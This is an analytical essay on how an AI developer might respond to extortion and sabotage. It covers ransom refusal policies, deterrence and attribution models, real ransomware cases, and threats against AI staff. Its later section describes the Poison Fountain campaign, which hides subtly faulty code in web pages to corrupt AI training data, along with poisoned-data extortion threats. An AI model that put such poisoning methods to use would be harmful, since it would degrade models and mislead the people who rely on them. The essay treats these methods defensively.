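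A record of refusals is more convincing than a statement. Suppose attackers think that 20% of companies never pay and that the rest pay half the time. After one known refusal, they should put the chance that Larkfield never pays at 33%, and after three, at 67%. With two demands a year, three refusals would take about 18 months and cost Larkfield $3 million more on average than paying each time. Attackers would also have to know about the refusals for their estimates to change.

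Board rules take the decision away from managers who are under pressure. A board could, for instance, require a unanimous vote before anyone sends money to an extortionist. Requiring a vote slows the company down in an emergency, and the directors who made the rule can repeal it within hours. Attackers normally can't see a board rule unless the company publishes it, although an intruder who has read the directors' email may know it. Attackers can also tailor their demands to any exception. If payments below $100,000 don't need a vote, they can demand $99,000.

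A contract lets an outsider hold the company to its promise. Larkfield could agree to give a charity $3 million if it ever pays an extortionist, much as Schelling's house buyer bet against himself. The agreement costs nothing while Larkfield refuses, and when L is $20 million, the forfeit is larger than any saving from paying. It would fail in the $60 million case, where paying would save Larkfield $5 million, more than it would owe the charity. A similar promise to customers would be weaker, because those whose data was stolen might gladly release Larkfield from it. Attackers can read a published contract, but they can't easily tell whether the parties would waive it or whether Larkfield could hide a payment from the charity.

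Insurance can weaken a refusal policy. Clendenin (2007), in *"No Concessions" With No Teeth*, argued that kidnap and ransom insurance was undermining the American government's no-concessions policy. If Larkfield's insurer reimbursed the whole $1 million, paying would cost Larkfield $4 million on average, and breaking its policy would save $2 million instead of $1 million.

Different terms could have the opposite effect. Suppose the insurer excludes ransoms but covers half of any other loss. Larkfield's own L falls to $10 million, so paying and refusing both cost it $3 million, and it no longer has a financial reason to pay. Larkfield would have to pay premiums and probably meet the insurer's security requirements. But the insurer would still save $1 million on average if Larkfield paid, so it might offer to fund the ransom unless the contract forbade it. Attackers can learn the terms by stealing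 a copy of the policy, and can test them by making a demand just after coverage starts.

### Three public refusals

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, told clients on 7 October 2025 that it would not pay a hacker who claimed to have stolen a large amount of their data. According to Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won't Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025), the company had intelligence that a group called ShinyHunters planned to share the data. Salesforce refused even though it expected a leak, and much of the harm would fall on its clients.

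ShinyHunters also tried to extort Checkout.com, a payments company, in November 2025, after getting into an old file store that the company had failed to shut down properly. TechRadar's *Hacked company CTO refuses to pay ransom demand* reported that the files dated from 2020 and earlier and that the company thought they affected less than a quarter of its current merchants. Checkout.com apologized, began contacting customers and said it would donate the amount of the ransom to two universities for research on cybercrime.

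The donation showed that Checkout.com wasn't refusing just to save money. If Larkfield donated $1 million after each refusal, its yearly cost would rise from $12 million to $14 million, still less than the $15 million it would cost to pay. But a standing promise to donate would make the next refusal harder, because breaking the policy would save $2 million instead of $1 million.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had less to lose. An intruder used a stolen token to copy its code and threatened to release it unless the company paid. The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code* argued that the threat was empty because anyone could already download the code. Grafana didn't disclose which repositories were involved, so it's unclear whether all the copied code was public. The company cancelled the token, added security controls and refused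 to pay, citing the FBI's advice that paying doesn't guarantee the return of data and encourages more crime.

The same article contrasts Grafana with Instructure, whose learning platform holds personal information about students and staff. ShinyHunters breached Instructure twice in successive weeks, and the company reached an agreement with the group. Instructure received logs that supposedly showed the data had been destroyed, and assurances that nobody would extort its customers. Unconfirmed estimates put the payment at about $10 million.

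Companies are more likely to refuse when they can bear the consequences, so a company's public refusal doesn't prove that it would refuse a worse threat. Attackers can learn little from Grafana's refusal about what Larkfield would do to protect secret code. The refusals by Salesforce and Checkout.com didn't stop ShinyHunters from attacking Instructure, but they might still have discouraged further demands on those two companies, which is the purpose of a refusal policy. The reports on the three refusals describe the companies' immediate responses, but not whether the attackers later published the data or came back.

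### Payment bans and reporting duties

A legal ban binds a company more firmly than its own policy, because neither its managers nor its insurer can waive it. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The plan isn't yet law. The measures are due to go into a National Security Bill, and the government hasn't said when they will take effect.

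Most private companies would remain free to pay. According to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*, medium and large businesses would have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it and tell the authorities if they paid. The ban should also cover demands based on stolen data where the victim's computers still work. Organisations that break the ban could face fines. In July 2025 the UK government had proposed that businesses outside the ban give notice before paying, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* noted that the December announcement didn't mention this.

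Australia has required companies to report ransom payments since May 2025 but doesn't ban them, according to *UK*, an article in the German magazine IT-Administrator. Some American states, including North Carolina and Florida, have barred public bodies from paying since 2022.

Supporters of a ban on ransom payments argue that criminals will lose interest in victims who can't pay. A ban also spares victims from having to decide under pressure. Jen Ellis, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by Eastern Eye, thought a ban could encourage organisations to prepare better, though she doubted it would stop attacks. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents to the British consultation supported the ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered.

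Critics doubt that attackers will notice the British ban. At a workshop held in early 2025 by RUSI, a British defence think tank, some participants said that most attackers are opportunistic and don't specifically target Britain. They also thought British victims probably made up less than a tenth of the world total, so gangs would lose little income, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). Since payments were already falling, a further drop after the ban wouldn't prove that it had worked.

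A partial ban could also push attackers towards companies that are still allowed to pay. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom?* raised this possibility for the private sector, and the guerrillas in Argentina made the same switch. If that happened in Britain, a private AI developer would face more demands because of a law that didn't apply to it.

Critics also object that banning payment could harm victims. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* warned that critical services could be out of action for longer if victims cannot pay. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that a ban risks making criminals of desperate victims. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for a time with little apparent effect, and he thinks such laws may lead victims to negotiate in secret.

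Reporting duties let a company choose whether to pay but make a secret payment riskier. If the government keeps the reports confidential, they won't help attackers tell which companies pay and which refuse. They could still give researchers the figures Larkfield lacks, such as how often companies face another demand after paying and after refusing.

### Paying some of the time

Some decision theorists propose an alternative to always refusing. Suppose two people are dividing $10. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. The second person thinks $5 each is fair but is offered only $4. Always accepting would encourage low offers, but always refusing would waste money. The theorists suggest accepting with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets $6 slightly less than five times in six, for an average of just under $5, and would have done better by offering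 an equal split.

The same reasoning applies to extortion, except that the attacker's fair share is nothing. The victim pays just rarely enough that the attacker can't expect a profit. If an attempt costs the attacker c, the victim should pay a demand of R with a probability below c/R. Suppose that breaking into Larkfield and making the demand costs $50,000, including the risk of arrest. Larkfield could then pay a $1 million demand slightly less than 5% of the time. For a $1.5 million demand, the limit would fall to about 3.3%, so the attacker would gain nothing by asking for more.

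With this method, each demand would cost Larkfield about $5.95 million on average, compared with $6 million if it always refused. The saving is small because Larkfield can pay only rarely when the attack is so cheap compared with the ransom.

Larkfield can't see what the attacker spent, and an attacker who reuses the same tools on many victims may spend very little on each. If an attempt costs $10,000, a 5% chance of receiving $1 million gives the attacker an expected profit of $40,000. If the attacker can sell the stolen code for $500,000 anyway, that sale more than covers the cost of the theft. Adding an extortion demand then requires only sending a message and waiting for an answer, so almost any chance of payment makes it worthwhile.

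Defenders of the approach reply that a victim who knows nothing about the attacker's costs should refuse, and that one with partial information should estimate them cautiously. This advice is sensible, but it gives a company in Larkfield's position a policy hardly different from always refusing.

Larkfield would also need to follow the random draw. Whenever the draw came up "refuse" on a $1 million demand, Larkfield could still save $1 million by paying, so it would need the same contracts or board rules as a company that never pays. Attackers would also have trouble checking how often Larkfield pays. With two demands a year and a 5% chance of paying each, it would pay about once in ten years. Attackers who heard about that payment couldn't tell whether Larkfield had followed its policy or broken it.

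## Deterring attackers whose identity is unknown

Larkfield has no idea who sent its message, so it can't threaten to punish them. It can still make the next attempt a bad investment. An attacker who only wants money will leave a company alone if

chance of payment × R < cost of the attempt + chance of capture × penalty

The left side is what the attacker can expect to earn. The penalty is the sum of money whose loss would hurt the attacker as much as the punishment, so it covers prison, confiscated savings and lost career prospects. The earlier $50,000 cost of an attempt on Larkfield included the risk of arrest, but the cost here covers only time and tools, and the risk of arrest is counted separately.

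Suppose the attacker demands $1 million and police catch 2% of such attackers. These figures are again illustrative.

| Chance of payment | Expected payment | Left after the $50,000 cost | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $250,000 | $200,000 | $10 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | nothing | none |

At 5% the attacker only breaks even, so the slightest risk of arrest is enough to tip the balance.

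An attacker who would give up $500,000 to avoid each year in prison would have to expect 20 years in prison to be deterred if the chance of payment is 25%, but only five years if it is 10%. For comparison, SecurityWeek's *Australia Arrests 2 Alleged TeamPCP Hackers* reports that TeamPCP's alleged leader faces between 3 and 20 years.

Catching more attackers would help too. But with the penalty at $2.5 million, police would have to catch 8% of attackers instead of 2% to offset a rise in the chance of payment from 10% to 25%. Larkfield can lower the chance of payment with a refusal policy that attackers know about, but it can't control how many attackers the police catch.

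If better security raised the cost of an attempt to $150,000, the penalty needed to deter an attacker with a 25% chance of being paid would fall from $10 million to $5 million. If it also stopped half of all attempts before the attacker had anything to threaten with, the chance of payment per attempt would fall to 12.5%, and the attacker would expect to lose $25,000 even without any risk of arrest. Refusing to pay and blocking attacks can therefore deter attackers even when no one can identify them.

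### Attackers who don't need the payment

The condition has to change if an attacker can profit without a ransom. Even if Larkfield never paid a ransom, deterring a thief who could sell its code for $500,000 would require a penalty of $22.5 million.

A refusal policy could still discourage the thief from adding a demand. Suppose writing to Larkfield costs $1,000 and raises the chance of capture from 2% to 3%, because investigators can try to trace the message. With a penalty of $2.5 million, the demand has an expected cost of $26,000, so it is worth sending only if the chance of payment is above 2.6%.

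Some attackers enjoy the harm they cause. If seeing Larkfield's code published is worth $100,000 to an attacker, he gets that satisfaction when Larkfield refuses to pay. Even if he had no chance of being paid, deterring him would take a penalty of $2.5 million. Denial works better against him, since he would give up if an attempt cost $150,000.

If each attempt carries an independent 2% chance of capture, someone who attacks 50 companies has about a 64% chance of being caught at some point. But an attacker who already expects a long sentence for the first 49 attacks may not worry much about the added punishment for the 50th.

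### False accusations and false flags

So far, we have assumed that the police catch either the right person or nobody. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies what happens when a defender may blame the wrong party, with cyberwarfare between states in mind. In its game, several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of the malicious code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It gains from retaliating against the guilty party and loses from retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough who attacked.

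The defender can make three kinds of mistake: it can perceive an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or blame the wrong attacker (misidentification). In 1998, for example, the US Department of Defense first blamed Iraq for break-ins to its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

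In the model, attackers compare the benefit of attacking with the increase in their chance of punishment. False accusations weaken deterrence because they punish people who did not attack. Suppose police catch 2% of those who attack Larkfield but also wrongly convict 1% of the hackers who could have attacked it and didn't. Attacking then raises a hacker's risk of conviction by only one percentage point, so if the chance of payment is 25%, the penalty needed to deter an attack doubles to $20 million.

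An attacker that becomes more aggressive also makes attacking safer for others, because the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. Some attackers plant evidence against somebody else, which is known as a false flag. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was an easy country to suspect after its hack of Sony Pictures.

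Baliga and colleagues found that an attacker planning a false flag does best to imitate someone who is aggressive, easy to copy, and easy to detect and identify. TeamPCP is now easy to copy. In *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, Krebs (2026) reported that the source code for the third version of TeamPCP's worm appeared online in May. The group then offered $1,000 to whoever used it for the largest supply-chain attack. A company that finds the worm on its machines therefore can't conclude that TeamPCP put it there.

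### Why better detection can backfire

Better evidence often strengthens deterrence. Baliga and colleagues proved that reducing false alarms always strengthens it, as does detecting more attacks if the defender correctly identifies who carried out the newly detected ones. But they also constructed examples in which better evidence leads to more attacks, because the attackers know about the improvement and adjust.

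In one example, the United States watches for attacks from North Korea, the only potential attacker. Its alarm goes off in three-quarters of attacks and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. It is willing to retaliate only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, and they can find it in a quarter of attacks. The table shows the results scaled to 48 opportunities to attack.

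| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12 | 16 |
| Attacks that set off only the ordinary alarm | 9 | 8 |
| Attacks in which analysts find the code | 0 | 4 |
| Attacks missed | 3 | 4 |
| False alarms | 9 | 8 |
| Chance of retaliation after an ordinary alarm | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

Before the discovery, half of the alarms are real, which is just enough for the United States to be willing to retaliate. After it, if North Korea kept attacking at the old rate, alarms without the telltale code would more often be false, and the United States would ignore them. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until half of the alarms without the code are real. The United States always retaliates when it finds the code, but it finds the code too rarely for this alone to deter attacks. The United States retaliates by mistake less often than before, but it is worse off if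 each attack does enough damage.

In the other example, Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but one of its signals can come only from a Saudi attack. It then buys better sensors, which detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss but make them look like Saudi attacks.

At the original attack rates, only 38% of the attacks that look Saudi would now be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking whenever it can. As a result, only 62% of the attacks that look Israeli are now Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for those too. Israel, which had used 80% of its opportunities to attack, then uses all of them.

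A company can also improve detection while becoming less able to identify the attacker. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender is one of the 20 employees with access to its code. It installs software that flags a guilty employee 90% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. An employee it flags has only about a 32% chance of being guilty. If Larkfield dismissed everyone the software flagged, most of them would probably be innocent.

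### Warnings that nobody can check

A defender may hope to deter attackers by announcing what it could do to them. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models such announcements as a game with one attacker. The defender's ability to retaliate is either high or low, and only the defender knows which. Economists call its announcement cheap talk because the defender loses nothing by claiming either level and can't prove its claim. Demonstrating a cyber weapon to prove it would make the weapon useless.

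The attacker can't simply trust the defender's claims, because a weak defender would then claim to be strong. In some equilibria the attacker learns nothing from the claims, while in others the attacker learns a little and an attack becomes less likely.

Welburn and colleagues also found equilibria in which the defender does better by encouraging attacks, an effect they call "anti-deterrence". When attacks are more frequent, the defender retaliates less often against a potential attacker who did nothing. The defender's claims can also steer attacks towards the times when it is strongest. The effect depends on the defender gaining something from retaliation.

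A simpler version of the game, in which the attacker knows how strong the defender is, shows why false alarms matter so much. If punishment is severe enough, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker attacks with probability

π₂w / (π₁r + π₂w)

where π₁ is the chance of an alarm after an attack, π₂ is the chance of a false alarm, r is the defender's gain from retaliating correctly and w is its loss from retaliating by mistake. Suppose π₁ is 0.8, π₂ is 0.1, r is 0.5 and w is 1. The attacker then attacks 20% of the time. Halving the false alarms reduces this to about 11%, because the defender can trust its alarms more.

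### What carries over to a company

These models describe states, which can respond to an attack with sanctions, cyberattacks or missiles. The Stimson Center (2025) points out that private companies can help with technical attribution, but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. A company that hacked back would usually break the law, and might damage a computer belonging to another victim.

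Larkfield can't retaliate, so it can't use the advice on retaliation. Baliga and colleagues found, for instance, that gaining a more destructive weapon always improves a state's deterrence, whereas gaining a milder one can weaken it because the state may choose the milder response when it is unsure who attacked. They also found that states should commit to retaliating more than they would otherwise want to, though perhaps less after the most ambiguous attacks.

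The findings about evidence do apply to Larkfield. It can report someone to the police, sue them, dismiss them if they are an employee, or accuse them publicly, and each of these does harm if it has the wrong person. Larkfield should decide before an incident how sure it needs to be before acting. It should also value records that help identify an intruder, such as logs showing which device used a password, more than another alarm that only shows that something happened.

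The work on cheap talk also applies to corporate statements. A company that vows to pursue its attackers relentlessly gives them little reason to worry, because a company with no investigators could make the same vow.

### Taking away channels, payments and names

Even without knowing an extortionist's legal name, investigators can target what the extortionist depends on. Anonymous extortionists still need a channel for sending demands, a way to move payments to somewhere they can spend them, and a lasting pseudonym to build a reputation.

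In February 2024, in an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency, police seized the servers and leak site of the ransomware gang LockBit and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. They then used the site to publish information about the gang. Affiliates who logged in found a message saying that the police had their details, which gave them good reason to doubt that LockBit could protect anyone.

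In May 2024 the authorities named a Russian citizen they believed was behind the pseudonym LockBitSupp and imposed sanctions on him. He was beyond the reach of Western police, but sanctions make it legally risky for victims to pay. Naming an attacker can therefore make payment less likely even without an arrest.

The National Crime Agency reported that month that LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since the operation, and that its active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. Chainalysis later estimated that payments to the gang fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024. The agency was judging its own work, but the outside estimate of payments also shows a decline.

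The effect on extortion overall was probably smaller. LockBit had a new leak site running within days, and affiliates who left could join other gangs. The agency found that 114 of the 194 affiliates appeared never to have made money from LockBit, which suggests that some criminals join without a realistic idea of what they will earn. Such people may be slow to respond when the chance of payment falls.

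Investigators can also trace ransoms paid in bitcoin, because every transfer appears in a public ledger. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoin to a gang called DarkSide. The FBI traced the money and recovered 63.7 bitcoin, worth about $2.3 million at the time. To seize the funds, the FBI also needed the private key that controlled them.

Other currencies are harder to trace. TeamPCP offered its contest prize in Monero, which conceals the sender, the recipient and the amount. But criminals eventually have to turn most of their earnings into ordinary money, and the services that help them serve many gangs. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP assists Europol disruption of $542 million money laundering operation* describes one such service, AudiA6, which allegedly had two administrators operating from Georgia. Its customers included a ransomware group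 that had extorted an Australian business.

Closing a laundering service makes extortion less profitable if the remaining services charge more or steal from their customers. If laundering costs an attacker 30% of a $1 million ransom, R falls to $700,000 for the attacker. With a 25% chance of payment, the penalty needed to deter the attack then falls from $10 million to $6.25 million.

### Paying for information

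A victim can also spend money on catching the attacker. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, received a demand for $20 million from criminals who had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' data. The company refused to pay and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction.

In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced that police in Hyderabad, India, had arrested a former customer service agent. He thanked the police and didn't mention the reward, so it is unclear whether the reward helped. The agent also may not have been one of the people who sent the demand. The case is therefore inconclusive evidence about deterrence.

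One advantage of a reward over a warning is that the company has to pay if somebody meets the terms. Suppose Larkfield offers $1 million for information leading to a conviction, and this raises the chance of capture from 2% to 6%. The penalty needed to deter an extortionist with a 25% chance of being paid falls from $10 million to about $3.3 million. Even if every conviction led to a payout, the reward would cost Larkfield an average of $60,000 per attack.

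Rewards should work best against groups, because every accomplice is a potential informer. An accomplice promised $200,000 from a ransom that has a 25% chance of being paid can expect $50,000 on average, far less than the reward. He might still stay silent if he feared revenge or prosecution, or if the reward's terms excluded participants. A large reward also attracts false tips, which take time to check and may point to innocent people.

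### How investigators found the TeamPCP suspects

The arrests of two alleged TeamPCP members in August 2026 show how a pseudonym can fail to hide someone's identity. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain chaos* (Otto, 2026) describes how researchers at Flare, a Canadian security company, traced the 21-year-old suspect. From an alias on GitHub, they found an account in his own name at a service that pays people for reporting software flaws. They also found a profile that listed a web domain used to control the worm.

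They then traced a password linked to a school email address through databases of stolen credentials to his other accounts. One of these, a gaming profile, had the same picture of a cat in front of several monitors as one of TeamPCP's Telegram identities. Flare concluded with high confidence that he ran the group. The suspect had apparently left much of this trail years earlier, before he had any reason to hide.

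An analyst at Google described the group differently, telling Krebs that TeamPCP was a community of skilled individuals with one clear central figure, whom Krebs identified as someone else. The disagreement matters for deterrence because a loose community can carry on without two of its members, whereas arresting a gang's leader may end the gang.

The investigation was fairly quick by the standards of cybercrime. Information Age's *Australian youths charged over cybercrime syndicate* reported that it began in April 2026 after tip-offs to the Australian police and the FBI, about four months before the arrests. But the attack on Mistral came in May, after the investigation had begun. Mistral's code was on sale again in September, which shows that police can arrest suspects without recovering the stolen files.

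The charges against the 21-year-old include dealing in criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more and refusing an order to hand over passwords. According to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* (2026), a court denied one of the men bail, and their next hearing was due on 18 September. Arrests and charges are not convictions, so it is too early to say what penalty the next attacker should expect. Charlie Eriksen, the researcher who has followed the group, told Otto that the conditions behind it hadn't changed and that "there will be another TeamPCP".

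Arrests also haven't stopped ShinyHunters. In June 2025, French police detained four people suspected of running the criminal marketplace BreachForums, including one who reportedly used the name ShinyHunters. Months later, attackers using that name tried to extort Salesforce and Checkout.com. When several people share a pseudonym, the others can keep using it after one is arrested, and a newcomer can adopt it to benefit from the group's reputation.

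### Hidden networks and AI tools

Attackers can hide their computers better than their habits. The Invisible Internet Project (I2P) conceals who is communicating by relaying encrypted traffic through its users' machines. Researchers usually map the network by collecting entries from a shared directory, but participation in the directory is voluntary.

In *Fifty Shades of Darknet*, Muntaka, Hussein and Bou Abdo (2026) used three machines to test whether a host can stay out of the network's directory and still provide a service. The first machine hosted a service without listing itself in the directory. The second knew the service's address and could use it throughout. The third made hundreds of directory queries and never found the host. They concluded that nobody can deter the operator of such a host by attributing its infrastructure through the directory.

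The test involved one hidden host and searches of the directory only. Muntaka and colleagues acknowledge that investigators could still examine an infected computer or analyse traffic across the whole network, but consider this too slow for most defenders. A host that only trusted partners can reach suits malware better than extortion, because an extortionist has to give victims a way to reply.

One recommendation is to pay more attention to an attacker's behaviour, such as their choice of targets, tools and working rhythm. This would work well enough against someone who reuses passwords and pictures, but it is less reliable against an attacker who copies somebody else's tools, as in a false flag attack.

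The effect of AI on attribution is harder to judge. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered how advances in AI might affect nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the nature of such conflict, including that quick or exact attribution is difficult. He found no single answer to whether AI would favour attack or defence overall, and he describes his assessments as preliminary.

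AI could make attribution harder by disguising the writing style of ransom notes, but it could also help investigators search leaked databases for reused names and passwords. According to the Computer Crime Research Center, researchers who track TeamPCP think language models have made large campaigns possible for less experienced hackers. That would add suspects after each attack and make skilled attackers harder to single out. But beginners may be more likely to leave the kind of trail that Flare followed.

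## Dealing with attackers who want AI development stopped

Making extortion unprofitable discourages attackers who want money. It does little to deter someone who thinks AI is dangerous or unjust and wants Larkfield to stop building models, because that person values the damage itself.

Suppose Larkfield receives another anonymous message. The writer, whom we'll call the objector, also claims to have poisoned the training data, but demands that Larkfield stop training models for good instead of paying. If Larkfield refuses, the objector will keep the list of poisoned documents secret. Larkfield again sees a 50% chance that the claim is true. For the sender who wanted $2 million, it multiplied that by a 60% chance of following through, since someone after money might lose interest once refused. The objector wants the model to fail anyway, so the 60% becomes 100% and p rises from 0.3 to 0.5.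 (All these numbers are illustrative.) For the same reason, the objector needs no reputation, timer or other commitment to make the threat credible.

Offering money wouldn't help. A paid objector would still want the model to fail, so q would equal p.

Giving in to the actual demand would remove the danger, because nobody can poison a model that Larkfield doesn't train. With q at zero and L at $20 million, that is worth up to $10 million. But if Larkfield's AI business is worth $400 million, closing it costs 40 times as much. Larkfield could have ruled this out without estimating any probabilities, because p − q can't be more than 1, so giving in is never worthwhile if it costs more than L.

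Smaller demands are harder to dismiss. If the objector only wanted Larkfield to drop one military customer worth $1 million, agreeing might be the right choice under the payment rule, but only if the objector then left the company alone. Someone who wants all AI development to end has good reason to make another demand.

A warning gives Larkfield a chance to search its data, so the objector has reason to send one only if Larkfield seems likely enough to give in. Suppose silent sabotage works 40% of the time and announced sabotage 20%, and the objector values the end of Larkfield's AI work ten times as much as one ruined model. Announcing the attack is then the better plan only if the chance that Larkfield gives in is above about 2%. If the objector believed that Larkfield had a policy of refusing, they would put the chance below that and attack silently. Without the warning, Larkfield's expected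 loss would be $8 million instead of $4 million. This doesn't mean Larkfield should seem willing to give in, which would invite more threats. But Larkfield can infer little from a lack of threats about whether such people are trying to harm it.

Other opponents of AI run campaigns but offer no terms for ending them, so the developer has nothing to accept or refuse. There may also be nobody who could call the campaign off.

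### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is a campaign of this kind. Its organizers give website owners links to faulty data to hide in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers will follow them. Futurism, relaying an article in The Register, quoted the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The organizers say they agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Their spokesperson called the project a weapon and argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

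The organizers are anonymous. According to Futurism, The Register's source said the organizers work for major American AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, relaying the same article, reported that there are five and that only some work at major companies. Neither account adds independent confirmation. The organizers would also have a motive to claim inside knowledge even if they had none, because it makes the campaign sound more dangerous.

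The data consists of computer code with subtle logic errors, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. One sample, which appeared in atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, is a program that calculates how large the Earth looks from a Starlink satellite. It gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and subtracts the satellite's altitude where it should add it. A reader could easily miss both errors. But the subtraction makes the program try to calculate the arcsine of a number above 1, which doesn't exist, so a developer who ran it at that altitude would see it crash. Other samples may fail less obviously.

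Anthropic's research on how few documents can poison a model encouraged the organizers, but it may not help them much. The documents in that research all contained the same trigger, so they all reinforced the same association. Participants in the Hacker News discussion said that Poison Fountain generates different text every time, which makes it harder to filter but also keeps the errors from reinforcing one another. The damage probably depends more on how much of the training data is faulty, and a few hundred pages of unrelated mistakes would be a tiny share.

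None of these accounts includes a measurement of damage to any model or a count of the websites taking part. Futurism wrote that it was unclear how many would join and whether AI companies could easily filter out the data. Several Hacker News commenters expected large developers to remove it with methods they already use against junk text, but these commenters were also anonymous and didn't test this.

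If the campaign works, it will hurt others besides AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned of collateral damage, and people who rely on a model's code or advice would be obvious victims. Website owners also take a risk. One commenter noted that a site that automatically passes on files from someone else's server may publish anything that server sends.

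Poison Fountain's stated purpose makes it attempted sabotage, carried out by contaminating data. It isn't extortion, because an AI company can't end it by paying, apologizing or changing how it collects data. The stated purpose contains no offer to spare companies that pay for data, so it isn't a conditional threat, though one commenter saw it as a kind of copy protection that poisons only companies that take data without paying. Poison Fountain is also a protest, and some website owners may join simply because they are angry that companies took their work without asking. A developer could win those owners over by respecting their wishes, even though it has nothing to offer the organizers.

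### Violence and threats against staff

A Molotov cocktail attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set fire to an outside gate at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that he had allegedly smashed glass doors there with a chair and told security staff that he would burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that listed the names and addresses of AI executives.

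Besides the federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, he faces state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. He could be sentenced to between 19 years and life, according to Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026), and a judge ordered him held without bail. He has pleaded not guilty. His public defender called the charges excessive for what she considered essentially a property crime. At a hearing on 8 July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

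Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout, which is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Two days after the attack, somebody fired a shot from a car near Altman's home, and police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* treated this as a separate incident.

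The federal prosecutor in San Francisco said he would treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism. According to Gamereactor's *Man charged over Molotov attack targeting OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, that label depends on evidence that the attacker meant to influence public policy or coerce institutions. None of the reports mentions a demand that Altman could have met. In a document quoted by The Advocate, the suspect argued that someone who advocates killing "must lead by example", which suggests he was writing for other potential attackers.

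If the allegations are true, the man announced his plans to security guards at the company's front door, which made his capture almost certain, and he risked life in prison. The threat of punishment should have deterred him more than it would Larkfield's unknown extortionist, who faced a 2% chance of capture, but it failed. If the man was psychotic, he may not have weighed the risk at all.

Other threats came from people with different motives. A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by Hindustan Times, reported several cases, drawing on San Francisco police records. On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope bearing an executive's name. He told a guard that the executive was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt or arrested. Another man, who had applied to Anthropic under a false name, allegedly posted a threat to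 skin employees' children because he believed the company had stolen his work. He told police that he didn't really want to hurt anyone. In June an Oklahoma man wrote that he would bring a pistol to the office because he couldn't reach a human about a refund.

The refund threat is the closest of these to extortion, because a refund might have satisfied the man who sent it. It had nothing to do with stopping AI. Since a count of threats can include ones like this, a rise in the number doesn't by itself show that violent opposition to AI is growing.

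The only published trend comes from Liferaft, a company that scans social media and hidden websites for large corporations. It told the Journal that digital threats against AI executives and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May, then declined somewhat in June. Liferaft gave no absolute number, so the increase could be from 10 threats to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. The period includes the attack on Altman's home, which would have prompted a lot of angry talk, and such figures help Liferaft sell its monitoring. The increase may well be real, but a count of threats doesn't measure how many people are dangerous.

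### Monitoring critics

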